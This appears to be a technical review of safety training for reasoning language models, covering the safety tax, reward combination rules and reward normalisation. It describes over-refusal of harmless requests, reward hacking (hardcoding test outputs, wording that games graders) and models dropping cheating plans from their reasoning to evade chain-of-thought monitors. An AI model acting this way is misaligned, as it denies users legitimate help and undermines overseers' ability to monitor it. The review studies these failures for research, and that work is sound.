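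Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, blame the loss in reasoning on training text that is unlike the model's own. Their method, distribution-grounded refinement, has the model rewrite each safety example in its own words before training on it. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or includes comments on the instructions, they keep the original text. They tested this on s1.1-7B, again using supervised training with no reasoning problems in the data. Besides DirectRefusal, they used STAR-1, whose long reasoning comes from DeepSeek-R1, and R1-ACT, whose responses follow a fixed three-step structure. The reasoning scores below are average accuracy on four benchmarks, and the safety scores are the average percentage of safe responses on three.

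| Training data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the models still finished at least 9 points below where they started. The pattern was similar on s1.1-32B, where accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal text and to 60.1% with the rewritten text. Some of the loss may remain because Xie and colleagues rewrote the data only once, before training, whereas Chen and colleagues had needed fresh samples at every pass to avoid severe forgetting.

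They also varied the number of original DirectRefusal examples, and accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600. With the total fixed at 600, rewriting all of the examples instead of none raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments appear to include the same condition, 600 original examples, but accuracy was 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. Differences of ten points between single runs may therefore mean little, though the effect of rewriting is much larger than that.

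It is less clear that rewriting helps because it uses the model's own wording. Rewriting helped DirectRefusal and R1-ACT greatly but STAR-1 very little. Only the first two use rigid templates, so rewriting may work mainly by breaking up the repetition. Xie and colleagues attribute low word overlap on MATH500 to safety templates that the trained models keep repeating. If that is right, part of the safety tax is over-refusal, with the model declining to do mathematics.

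Some of the measured loss may also come from the scoring. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 19.2% on MATH500 in this evaluation, compared with 77.2% in Cho and colleagues' evaluation. The gap suggests that answer format or the 5,000-token limit strongly affects the score, and safety training could easily change how a model formats its answers.

A third possible cause is that safety training overwrites weights that reasoning depends on. Xie and colleagues describe an existing method, RPSA, that identifies those weights by their Fisher information (roughly, how strongly the model's predictions depend on each one) and freezes them. Their own evidence is indirect. In one experiment they used QLoRA, which freezes all the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Trained this way on rewritten DirectRefusal data, the model scored 98.7% on safety and 59.2% on reasoning, so there was no tax.

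An odd result in the control run weakens this otherwise strong evidence. Training with QLoRA on the original text did not change any of the three safety scores, which suggests that the model learned nothing. The QLoRA runs also used one fifth the learning rate of the full fine-tuning runs, so the smaller steps, rather than the frozen weights, might have protected reasoning.

### How a safety reward produces over-refusal

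Suppose a reward model scores responses only for safety. If two of four responses to a harmful request refuse and two comply, GRPO gives each refusal an advantage of 0.87 and each compliant response −0.87. For a harmless request, a helpful answer and a refusal are both safe, so they get the same reward and every advantage is 0. Training on harmful requests therefore makes refusals more likely, and harmless requests provide no opposing gradient, no matter how many are in the batch.

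The damage depends on how well the policy distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, a toy policy might refuse harmful requests with probability $\sigma(b+2)$ and harmless ones with probability $\sigma(b-2)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training can change only $b$, a general tendency to refuse.

| $b$ | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
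| 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 3 | 99% | 73% |

The safety reward keeps rising with $b$, so training on it alone keeps pushing the policy down the table. If we add a reward of 1 for answering a harmless request and 0 for refusing it, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the expected total is proportional to $\sigma(b+2)+1-\sigma(b-2)$, which is greatest at $b=0$. A real policy could earn more by learning to distinguish the two kinds of request, and the combined reward would reinforce that learning.

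In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how reinforcement learning with safety rewards affected DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Before this training, the model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts on average across three test sets. Afterward, it refused 47.7%. When they added harmless prompts and a reward for answering them, the rate was 22.3%. Safety fell only slightly, from 99.0% to 96.1% on average across two benchmarks. Gating or multiplying the rewards can also discourage needless refusals.

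The run that refused nearly half of the harmless prompts had mathematics and programming problems in its training mix. Such problems look nothing like dangerous requests, so they don't teach a model to tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. A model learns this from harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

Supervised training produces the same failure with as few as ten examples. Xie and colleagues tested s1.1-7B on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Before safety training, the model answered all of them. It answered 49.8% after training on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples and 51.8% after training on ten. Mixing harmful and harmless examples helps. After training on the full, mixed R1-ACT dataset, which teaches the model to judge whether a request is harmful before responding, it answered 81.2%. After training on ten R1-ACT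 examples, all harmful, it answered 43.8%.

### Reinforcement learning without mathematics prompts

Huang and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) tested this by comparing supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1 with reinforcement learning on the same prompts, with no mathematics added. The reinforcement-learning runs used REINFORCE++ (a policy-gradient method with clipping and a KL penalty) and a general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters. AttaQ and AIR-Bench measure safety on a scale from 0 to 1.

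| Model | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 92.0 | 46.3 | 30.5 |
| + supervised | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 91.8 | 46.9 | 31.9 |
| + reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 92.3 | 49.5 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 96.4 | 74.2 | 40.6 |
| + supervised | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 95.5 | 74.7 | 42.6 |
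| + reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 96.4 | 75.2 | 44.1 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves reasoning and supervised training often damages it. The first claim is well supported, since both models became safer after reinforcement learning and their average reasoning scores rose by about a point. But supervised training on the STAR-1 dataset didn't lower the average either. It stayed at 54.5% for the first model and rose from 67.7% to 68.1% for the second. The damage from supervised training came mainly from two other datasets, SafeChain and R2D-R1, and the paper includes no reinforcement learning runs on those prompts.

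Jia and colleagues also offer an explanation based on exploration. They measured the model's uncertainty (entropy) about the next token at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where reasoning can change direction. On AIME 2024 problems, the average was 3.12 bits for the original 7-billion-parameter model, 2.73 after supervised training and 3.00 after reinforcement learning. They connect the lower entropy after supervised training to weaker reasoning. However, it did no visible harm on AIME 2024, where the supervised model was slightly more accurate than the original.

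AIR-Bench counts refusals, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Neither safety benchmark would reveal over-refusal, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure in *Self-ReSET*. They trained on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts, again with no mathematics. Responses to harmful prompts earned a reward of 1 if they were safe, while those to harmless prompts earned it only if they were safe and not refusals.

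The safety-only training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every response has the same reward. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the share of safe responses to direct harmful requests rose from 40.1% to 95.6%. MATH500 accuracy went from 91.0% to 91.2%, and the share of XSTest questions the model answered rose from 91.2% to 95.2%. AIME 2024 accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Of two other models, one gained 2.1 points in AIME accuracy and the other stayed level, but the share of XSTest questions answered fell by 5.2 points for one of them.

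Self-ReSET adds a step to this. A guard model checks the policy's reasoning as it is generated and stops it where it becomes unsafe, and the policy must later continue from that point and recover. Safety against disguised requests rose from 70.5% to 91.3% on one benchmark for the 7-billion-parameter model, and AIME accuracy ended between 1.0 and 2.7 points above the original on all three models. So a model can keep its mathematical ability without training on mathematics, at least over a short run that also rewards helpful answers.

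### Adding mathematics prompts: RECAP and SAVeR²

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents RECAP, a method that also trains models to recover from bad reasoning, but takes that reasoning from other models. For half of the prompts in the safety and over-refusal sets, the policy has to continue from a flawed passage of up to 500 words. The passage leads toward compliance if the request is harmful and toward refusal if it is harmless, so the policy has to change course to earn a high reward. The update applies only to tokens the policy wrote.

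This is joint training, because 3,000 of the 5,000 prompts were mathematics problems. Another 1,000 were harmful requests and 1,000 were harmless ones that invite over-refusal. Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with supervised training and ordinary DAPO on the same prompts. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, in percent:

| Training | Safe, StrongREJECT | Safe, WildJailbreak | Helpful, XSTest | MATH500 | GSM8K |
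|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 24.4 | 90.4 | 81.0 | 90.3 |
| Supervised | 73.5 | 71.6 | 80.0 | 81.9 | 91.3 |
| DAPO | 96.8 | 72.9 | 78.0 | 82.2 | 93.7 |
| RECAP | 99.7 | 88.8 | 91.9 | 83.6 | 93.7 |

Mathematics improved under all three methods, as expected given how many mathematics problems were in the training mix. Peng and colleagues credit the flawed passages with RECAP's gains over ordinary training, but DAPO did equally well on GSM8K, and the difference on MATH500 is seven questions. The passages clearly matter for over-refusal. Unlike RECAP, DAPO made this model less helpful on XSTest, even though a fifth of its training prompts were harmless ones of the relevant kind. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no such drop under DAPO. Peng and colleagues also ran ablations without mathematics prompts, but they measured only safety and helpfulness, not reasoning.

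SAVeR² also uses joint training, applying GRPO after a short supervised warm-up to a mix of harmful requests and problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. Each response to a harmful request receives four scores: whether the reasoning assesses the danger, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two are consistent, and whether the answer offers useful advice along with the refusal. Training maximises the sum of these scores, weighted equally. Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, but GPT-4o grades the responses using written guidance for each prompt, so the rewards are closer to the output of a reward model than to a fixed check.

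SAVeR² also corrects the safety update when it conflicts with reasoning. Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the safety and reasoning objectives and $\eta$ the learning rate. For a small step, the reasoning performance lost by adding the safety update is approximately

$$-\eta\, g_s\cdot g_r$$

This is positive only when the gradients point in conflicting directions. In that case SAVeR² removes the conflicting part:

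$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\;g_s\cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

If $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_s=(-0.6,0.8)$, the corrected safety gradient is $(0,0.8)$. The loss to reasoning falls from $0.6\eta$ to zero, and the safety update keeps 80% of its length. The correction needs reasoning problems in every batch to compute $g_r$. Sun and colleagues also prefer reasoning problems whose gradients conflict least with safety, which preserves more of the safety update but leaves out the problems on which performance is most at risk.

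Average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% for the 14-billion-parameter one. For DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues report a drop from 86.6% to 85.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The claim that SAVeR² eliminates the tax is therefore slightly too strong. Its safety scores for the 7-billion-parameter model match those of the run without a reward for answering harmless prompts, so the headline results seem to come from a model that refused nearly half of such prompts.

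In ablations on that model, removing the general reasoning data lowered accuracy from the full method's 93.1% to 90.6% on MATH500, and from 33.7% to 30.1% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Removing the gradient correction instead lowered the scores to 90.6% and 32.5%. Even the full method scored about 6 points below the original model's 39.8% on LiveCodeBench.

### The same data in different hands

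All five studies that followed *Safety Tax* include STAR-1, so their results can be compared to check how stable the tax is. The table gives the change in MATH500 accuracy, in percentage points, after supervised training on STAR-1 and after reinforcement learning. For Zhang and colleagues and Peng and colleagues, the reinforcement-learning column gives results for ordinary DAPO.

| Study | Starting model | Supervised, STAR-1 | Reinforcement learning | Mathematics in the RL mix |
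|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | −27.1 | – | – |
| Jia and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −0.2 | +0.3 | No |
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | −0.9 | 0.0 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −2.9 | +0.2 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −1.6 | +0.5 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | −8.1 | +0.1 | No |
| Peng and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +0.8 | +1.2 | Yes |
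| Peng and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +0.8 | +2.4 | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −1.2 | −2.0 | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −2.4 | +0.3 | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −5.4 | −0.8 | Yes |

Supervised safety training lowered Qwen3-8B's reasoning scores by 0.9 points in one study and 8.1 in another. On AIME 2024, the first study found a gain of 0.5 points and the second a loss of 14.0. Both used the same starting model and dataset, so the difference must come from training settings or evaluation. Learning rate is an obvious candidate, since Xie and colleagues used one ten times higher than Jia and colleagues did and found by far the largest loss, although they also started from a different model.

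These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training inherently weakens reasoning. Supervised runs can avoid losses on mathematics, and reinforcement-learning runs mostly do, with or without mathematics prompts. The score changes in the reinforcement-learning runs are also small enough to be noise, since a MATH500 score near 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

Mathematics tests may miss losses in other skills, though. Sun and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO and a single reward for safe responses. MATH500 fell by only 1 point, but LiveCodeBench fell by 4.8, HumanEval (another programming test) by 4.9 and MMLU by 4.7. GRPO lowered the five-test average by 3.8 points, and supervised training on STAR-1 lowered it by 4.0. On the 14-billion-parameter model, GRPO lowered the average by only 0.9 points, compared with 4.7 for STAR-1.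 Jia and colleagues tested only mathematics and science questions, and Zhang and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their results would not have shown losses in programming or general knowledge.

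## Choosing the rewards and the rule that combines them

Whether a model learns to refuse too much depends heavily on which responses earn a high reward, as Sun and colleagues showed by rewarding answers to harmless prompts. Developers have to choose which qualities to score and how to combine the scores into the single number that the optimiser uses. Both choices can make reward hacking possible.

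### What each reward can miss

The most reliable signal is usually an answer check in mathematics, because persuasive wording can't affect a comparison with the known answer. However, a lucky guess or a right answer reached through faulty reasoning earns the same reward as a sound solution. Programming tests are easier to exploit, since a model can write the expected outputs into its program or, if it can edit the test file, replace the tests. Checks can also be too strict. In *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues score a model's calls to software tools by comparing the tool's name, the parameter names and the parameter values with a reference call, so a different call that would have worked equally well loses points.

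Format checks test only a response's structure. Liu and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the required fields appear in the right order and 0 otherwise. They also reward programs that run without errors, and an empty program would usually qualify. Such rewards are safer alongside one that checks the content. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with GRPO on rewards for passing tests and for being both correct and short. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, 14.1% of its programs crashed or failed to compile. With an added reward for error-free code, that fell to 3.9% and the share of tests passed rose from 63.2% to 65.6%, so the model wasn't earning the extra reward with empty programs. However, the share of responses that exceeded the length limit also rose, from 14.2% to 19.3%.

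If a safety classifier has only two labels, safe and unsafe, a model can get full marks by refusing every prompt. A third label for refusals lets developers accept them for harmful requests and penalise them for harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues made this distinction by withholding the reward from refusals of harmless prompts. This removes the easiest way to get a high score, but a model may still learn to give vague replies that the classifier doesn't label as refusals, or harmful replies worded so that it doesn't label them as unsafe.

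Reward models for helpfulness learn from judgements by people or by other models. These judgements tend to favour long, confident and agreeable responses, and a policy can learn to write such responses without becoming more useful. When a request is dangerous, a helpfulness model that ignores safety will also give its highest score to a complete answer.

A language model can also grade responses against a written policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this, with a separate policy for each category of risk. The policy on wrongdoing used to depend on whether the user was seeking instructions. It now depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm, for example through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. A broad overview of how car thieves operate is acceptable, but targeted, highly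 actionable help is not. Developers can read and revise a written policy more easily than a reward model's weights, but the grader still misses some problems. The model being trained may learn to add warnings that raise its score while leaving the dangerous details in place.

### Sums, gates and products

Suppose every response has a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1. These are four common ways to combine them:

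$$\text{weighted sum:}\quad r=w_s s+w_h h$$

$$\text{gate:}\quad r=\begin{cases}s+h & \text{if } s\ge t\\ s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$\text{product:}\quad r=s\,h$$

$$\text{choice by prompt type:}\quad r=\begin{cases}s & \text{if the prompt is harmful}\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The gate counts helpfulness only for responses that reach the safety threshold $t$. The table applies the rules to three responses to the same request, with weights of 1 in the sum.

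| Response | $s$ | $h$ | Sum | Gate | Product | By type, "harmful" | By type, "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful compliance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Safe partial help | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The sum, gate and product all rank safe partial help above refusal and harmful compliance. The gate also ranks refusal above harmful compliance, while the sum and the product rank the two equally.

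The sum and the product look very different in the table, but GRPO can't tell them apart here. Under both, the advantages are −0.58 for the refusal, −0.58 for harmful compliance and 1.15 for partial help. The reason is an identity:

$$s+h=1+s\,h-(1-s)(1-h)$$

The last term is zero when a response has a perfect score on either quality. The sum then equals the product plus 1, and the constant doesn't affect GRPO's advantages.

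The rules give different results when a policy complies with a dangerous request in all four of its samples and every safety score is therefore 0. The sum still gives the most useful response the highest reward, so training makes the model better at helping with the dangerous task. The product and the gate give all four responses zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

If a group contains only bare refusals and harmful compliance, every product is zero, so the product doesn't push the policy toward refusing, whereas the gate does. With all three responses in the group, the gate's advantages are 0.16 for the refusal, −1.07 for harmful compliance and 0.91 for partial help. A weighted sum with double the weight on safety gives the same advantages, because its rewards of 2, 1 and 2.6 are the gate's rewards plus 1. But among unsafe responses, the weighted sum still gives higher rewards for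 more effective help.

A product also lets helpfulness compensate for a small safety violation. A response scoring 0.7 on safety and 0.9 on helpfulness gets a reward of 0.63, slightly more than the 0.6 for a fully safe response that scores 0.6 on helpfulness. A gate that adds the helpfulness score only when safety reaches 0.8 would give the riskier response 0.7 and the safe one 1.6. But a gate is sensitive to noise near the threshold. If the classifier's safety estimate moves from 0.79 to 0.81, the reward for a very helpful response rises by almost a full point.

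Choosing by prompt type puts most of the burden on the label. With a "harmless" label, harmful compliance is the best response in the table, and with a "harmful" label, partial help earns no more than a refusal. DeepSeek's assignment of prompts to safety and helpfulness datasets works in this way. Meta had used a more cautious, piecewise rule for Llama 2 in 2023:

$$r=\begin{cases}s & \text{if the prompt is safety-related or } s<0.15\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

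The safety score is used as the reward whenever a response looks clearly unsafe, so harmful compliance earns 0 in the example even if the prompt isn't marked as safety-related. On unmarked prompts, partial help earns 0.6 and a refusal earns 0, as under the product. On marked prompts, however, both earn 1, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to do more than refuse.

### Safe-completions

OpenAI adopted the product of the rewards after seeing how easily a model trained to refuse could misjudge a prompt. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a request for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model with refusal training, answered in full when the request was worded like an engineering exercise but refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information.

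Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, begins with supervised examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, high-level help that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward $r_i=h_i s_i$, where $h_i$ is a helpfulness score and $s_i$ is a safety score. The safety score is 1 for a response that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a minor or borderline one.

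A response gets a high helpfulness score if it does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for example by refusing with a good explanation and useful alternatives. This fixes the product's weakness with refusals. A bare refusal may still score (1, 0), but one that explains the risk and suggests a legitimate source of help might score (1, 0.4) and receive a higher reward than harmful compliance. The supervised stage also makes it likely that each group of samples will include some refusals like this.

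To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions, and kept the rest of the training the same. They compared the versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. It was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues say the additional failures were probably less severe.

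Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a four-point scale. The scale gives a bare refusal 1, general safety advice 2 and concrete alternatives 3. The gain is less impressive than it sounds because safe-completion training rewards adding exactly that kind of advice and alternatives.

As a more independent check, human reviewers rated responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, OpenAI's automated graders found the two models equally safe and the safe-completion model about half a point more helpful.

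Yuan and colleagues found larger gains when they compared GPT-5 with o3. On the biology prompts, for example, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But these models differ in many ways besides safety training. Even the controlled experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the product, because the two versions differed in their supervised examples as well as their reward. It is good evidence that the whole method works better than refusal training, but not that a product works better than a gate or a well-chosen sum. The experiments measured only safety and helpfulness, so they don't show how the method affects reasoning.

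Some later work keeps refusals but tries to make them more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, describes a method that steers a model toward explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses.

### When one objective is much easier

Liu and colleagues found that when a model neglects one objective, raising that objective's weight often fails to fix the problem if the competing objective is much easier. They trained models on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. After about 100 steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was earning the full length reward, but its accuracy had dropped.

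They then tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model favour accuracy by lowering the weight on length while keeping the weight on accuracy at 1. Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses over the length limit by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 points under GDPO, their variant that normalises each reward separately. The share clearly rose only when the length weight was reduced to 0.25.

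GRPO's arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose all four answers to a problem are wrong and two of them are short. With a length weight of $w$, the rewards are $w$, $w$, 0 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels $w$, so the advantages are 0.87 for the short answers and −0.87 for the long ones whether $w$ is 1 or 0.25. Lowering the weight therefore doesn't weaken the training toward short wrong answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because small changes in the weight also had little effect under GDPO, where the weight doesn't cancel in the same way. Liu and colleagues also discarded uninformative groups during training, which may have removed some groups like this one.

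A gate avoids the problem by giving the length reward only when the answer is correct, so if all four answers are wrong, every reward is zero. Liu and colleagues compared the gated reward with the plain length reward on the 7-billion-parameter model, using equal weights. The last row shows the average of the paper's results on five mathematics benchmarks.

| | Before training | GRPO, plain | GRPO, gated | GDPO, plain | GDPO, gated |
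|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME accuracy (%) | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |
| AIME responses over 4,000 tokens (%) | 85.6 | 2.1 | 29.2 | 0.2 | 12.3 |
| Average accuracy (%) | 68.0 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 70.3 |

The gate loosened the length limit much more than moderate changes in weight did, and Liu and colleagues report that it also led to higher accuracy than reweighting alone. But its benefit depended on the algorithm. With GRPO, accuracy rose on AIME but not on average across benchmarks, while with GDPO the average rose by 1.4 points. Even GDPO's 4.6-point gain on AIME amounts to fewer than two of its 30 problems.

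With the gate in place, the weights started to work as intended. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of responses over the limit. Gating can therefore make weights a usable way to adjust the balance between rewards.

These experiments didn't involve safety, so applying their lesson to it takes some care. Liu and colleagues make the easy reward depend on the hard one. The usual safety gate instead makes helpfulness depend on safety, even though a model can easily get a perfect safety score by refusing. Because a refusal keeps its full safety reward, the model may learn to refuse before it learns to be both safe and helpful. Rewarding safety only when a response is also helpful would remove this shortcut. Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores does this, since the product is zero if either score is zero, but the helpfulness score must then give some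 credit to a good refusal.

### Whether to score the written reasoning

A safety reward can cover a model's reasoning or only its final answer. Jia and colleagues score both, as do Sun and colleagues and DeepSeek. Jia and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses to harmful requests were much safer when only the final answer was judged than when the reasoning was included. In their tests on requests involving deception, Qwen3-8B scored 0.90 for safety with its reasoning mode off and 0.71 with it on. They conclude that safety training needs to regulate the reasoning as well as the answer.

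A response can work out a dangerous procedure in its reasoning and then decline to share it in its answer. A reward that covers only the answer gives this response the full score for safety. GRPO may then reinforce the dangerous reasoning along with the refusal, since both get the same advantage. Anyone who can read the reasoning also gets the procedure. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because their developers can't stop users from reading the reasoning.

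OpenAI avoids scoring a model's reasoning so that people can use it to catch misbehaviour. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring of it. The safe-completion rewards already worked this way in 2025, with both scores based only on the prompt and the final response.

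A model might cheat on a programming test and write in its reasoning that it plans to do so. If a grader penalises that admission, the model can earn more reward by stopping cheating or by leaving the plan out of its reasoning. The reward can't distinguish the two if the grader misses the cheating itself. If the model keeps cheating but stops mentioning it, a monitor that reads the reasoning would lose its best evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) likewise describes a model that states its intention to cheat as easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

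OpenAI's position still allows some training on reasoning. In the supervised stage of safe-completions, a judge filters out examples with unsafe answers, and the model learns to imitate the reasoning in the rest, which refers to the written safety policy. This shapes how the model reasons without rewarding it for finding new ways to make its reasoning look good to a grader.

Developers have found it hard to keep graders away from reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes several failures to do so at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.) One failure exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning texts to the reward function and also affected two earlier models. OpenAI has disclosed that graders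 read the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models. It argued that this had not made their reasoning less useful for monitoring, and a reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. This is somewhat reassuring about accidental exposure, but a reward aimed directly at the reasoning could put much stronger pressure on it.

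Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it informative, either. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring.

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "unsafe reasoning". Jia and colleagues worry mainly about harmful content, such as a dangerous procedure, while OpenAI worries about losing evidence of a model's intentions. Penalising only dangerous procedures in the reasoning, and leaving admissions of cheating alone, might not resolve both worries. The same weights produce both kinds of reasoning, so a model that learns to be less explicit about procedures may also become less explicit about its plans.

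## Normalising the rewards

GRPO adds up a response's rewards and then divides the total by the standard deviation of the totals within the group. Adding first hides which rewards a response earned and gives the rewards that vary most the greatest influence on training. Several newer methods normalise each reward separately, which partly fixes these problems but can exaggerate small or mistaken differences.

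### How summing first loses information

GRPO normalises the total reward, so a response that earns two rewards can get no more credit than one that earns only one. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA show this with the smallest example, which has two binary rewards and two responses, so each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, their standard deviation is 0.71 and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages are the same. They use this example to motivate GDPO, which normalises each reward before adding them.

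| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without the standard deviation | Each reward normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |

Dropping the standard deviation also separates these cases, but it still gives responses with the same total the same advantage, whichever rewards they earned. Suppose one of four responses is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and one is both wrong and badly formatted. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives the first three an advantage of 0.5 each. Normalising each reward separately gives the correct response 0.63 and the well-formatted wrong ones 0.37 each, because correct answers were rarer in this group. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that the same loss of information occurs with continuous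 scores. They applied GDPO's normalisation to image captioning and report better results than with GRPO.

Normalising each reward separately doesn't always recover the difference. In the earlier group with accuracy and format scores of (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), each reward goes to half the responses, and the correct but badly formatted response still has an advantage of 0. The advantages also cancel in a three-response example from Liu and colleagues, where one reward is 1, 1, 0 and the other is 0, 0, 1. The first reward gives advantages of 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, the second gives exactly the opposite, and with equal weights they sum to 0. Liu and colleagues say GDPO's advantages are non-zero here, which is true of each reward on its own but not of their equally weighted sum.

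### The GDPO update

For response $i$ and reward $k$, GDPO computes a separate advantage within the group and then takes a weighted sum:

$$A_{i,k}=\frac{r_{i,k}-\operatorname{mean}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})},\qquad A_i=\sum_{k} w_k A_{i,k}$$

It then normalises the sums over every response to every prompt in the batch:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{A_i-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)+\epsilon}$$

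The batch-level step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. With four uncorrelated rewards of equal weight, the summed advantage is typically about twice as large as with one reward, which would act like a doubled learning rate. Because the step divides the advantages in every group by the same number, an advantage of 1.41 remains twice as large as one of 0.71. Liu and colleagues report that some runs failed to converge without this step.

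When each response has only one reward, as with DeepSeek's safety and helpfulness prompts, GDPO changes only the scaling across the batch.

### Rewards with different variances

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had already proposed normalising each reward within the group, without the batch-level step. Their reason was variance. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ and $\sigma$ that of the total, then in a very large group the correlation between the reward and GRPO's advantage is

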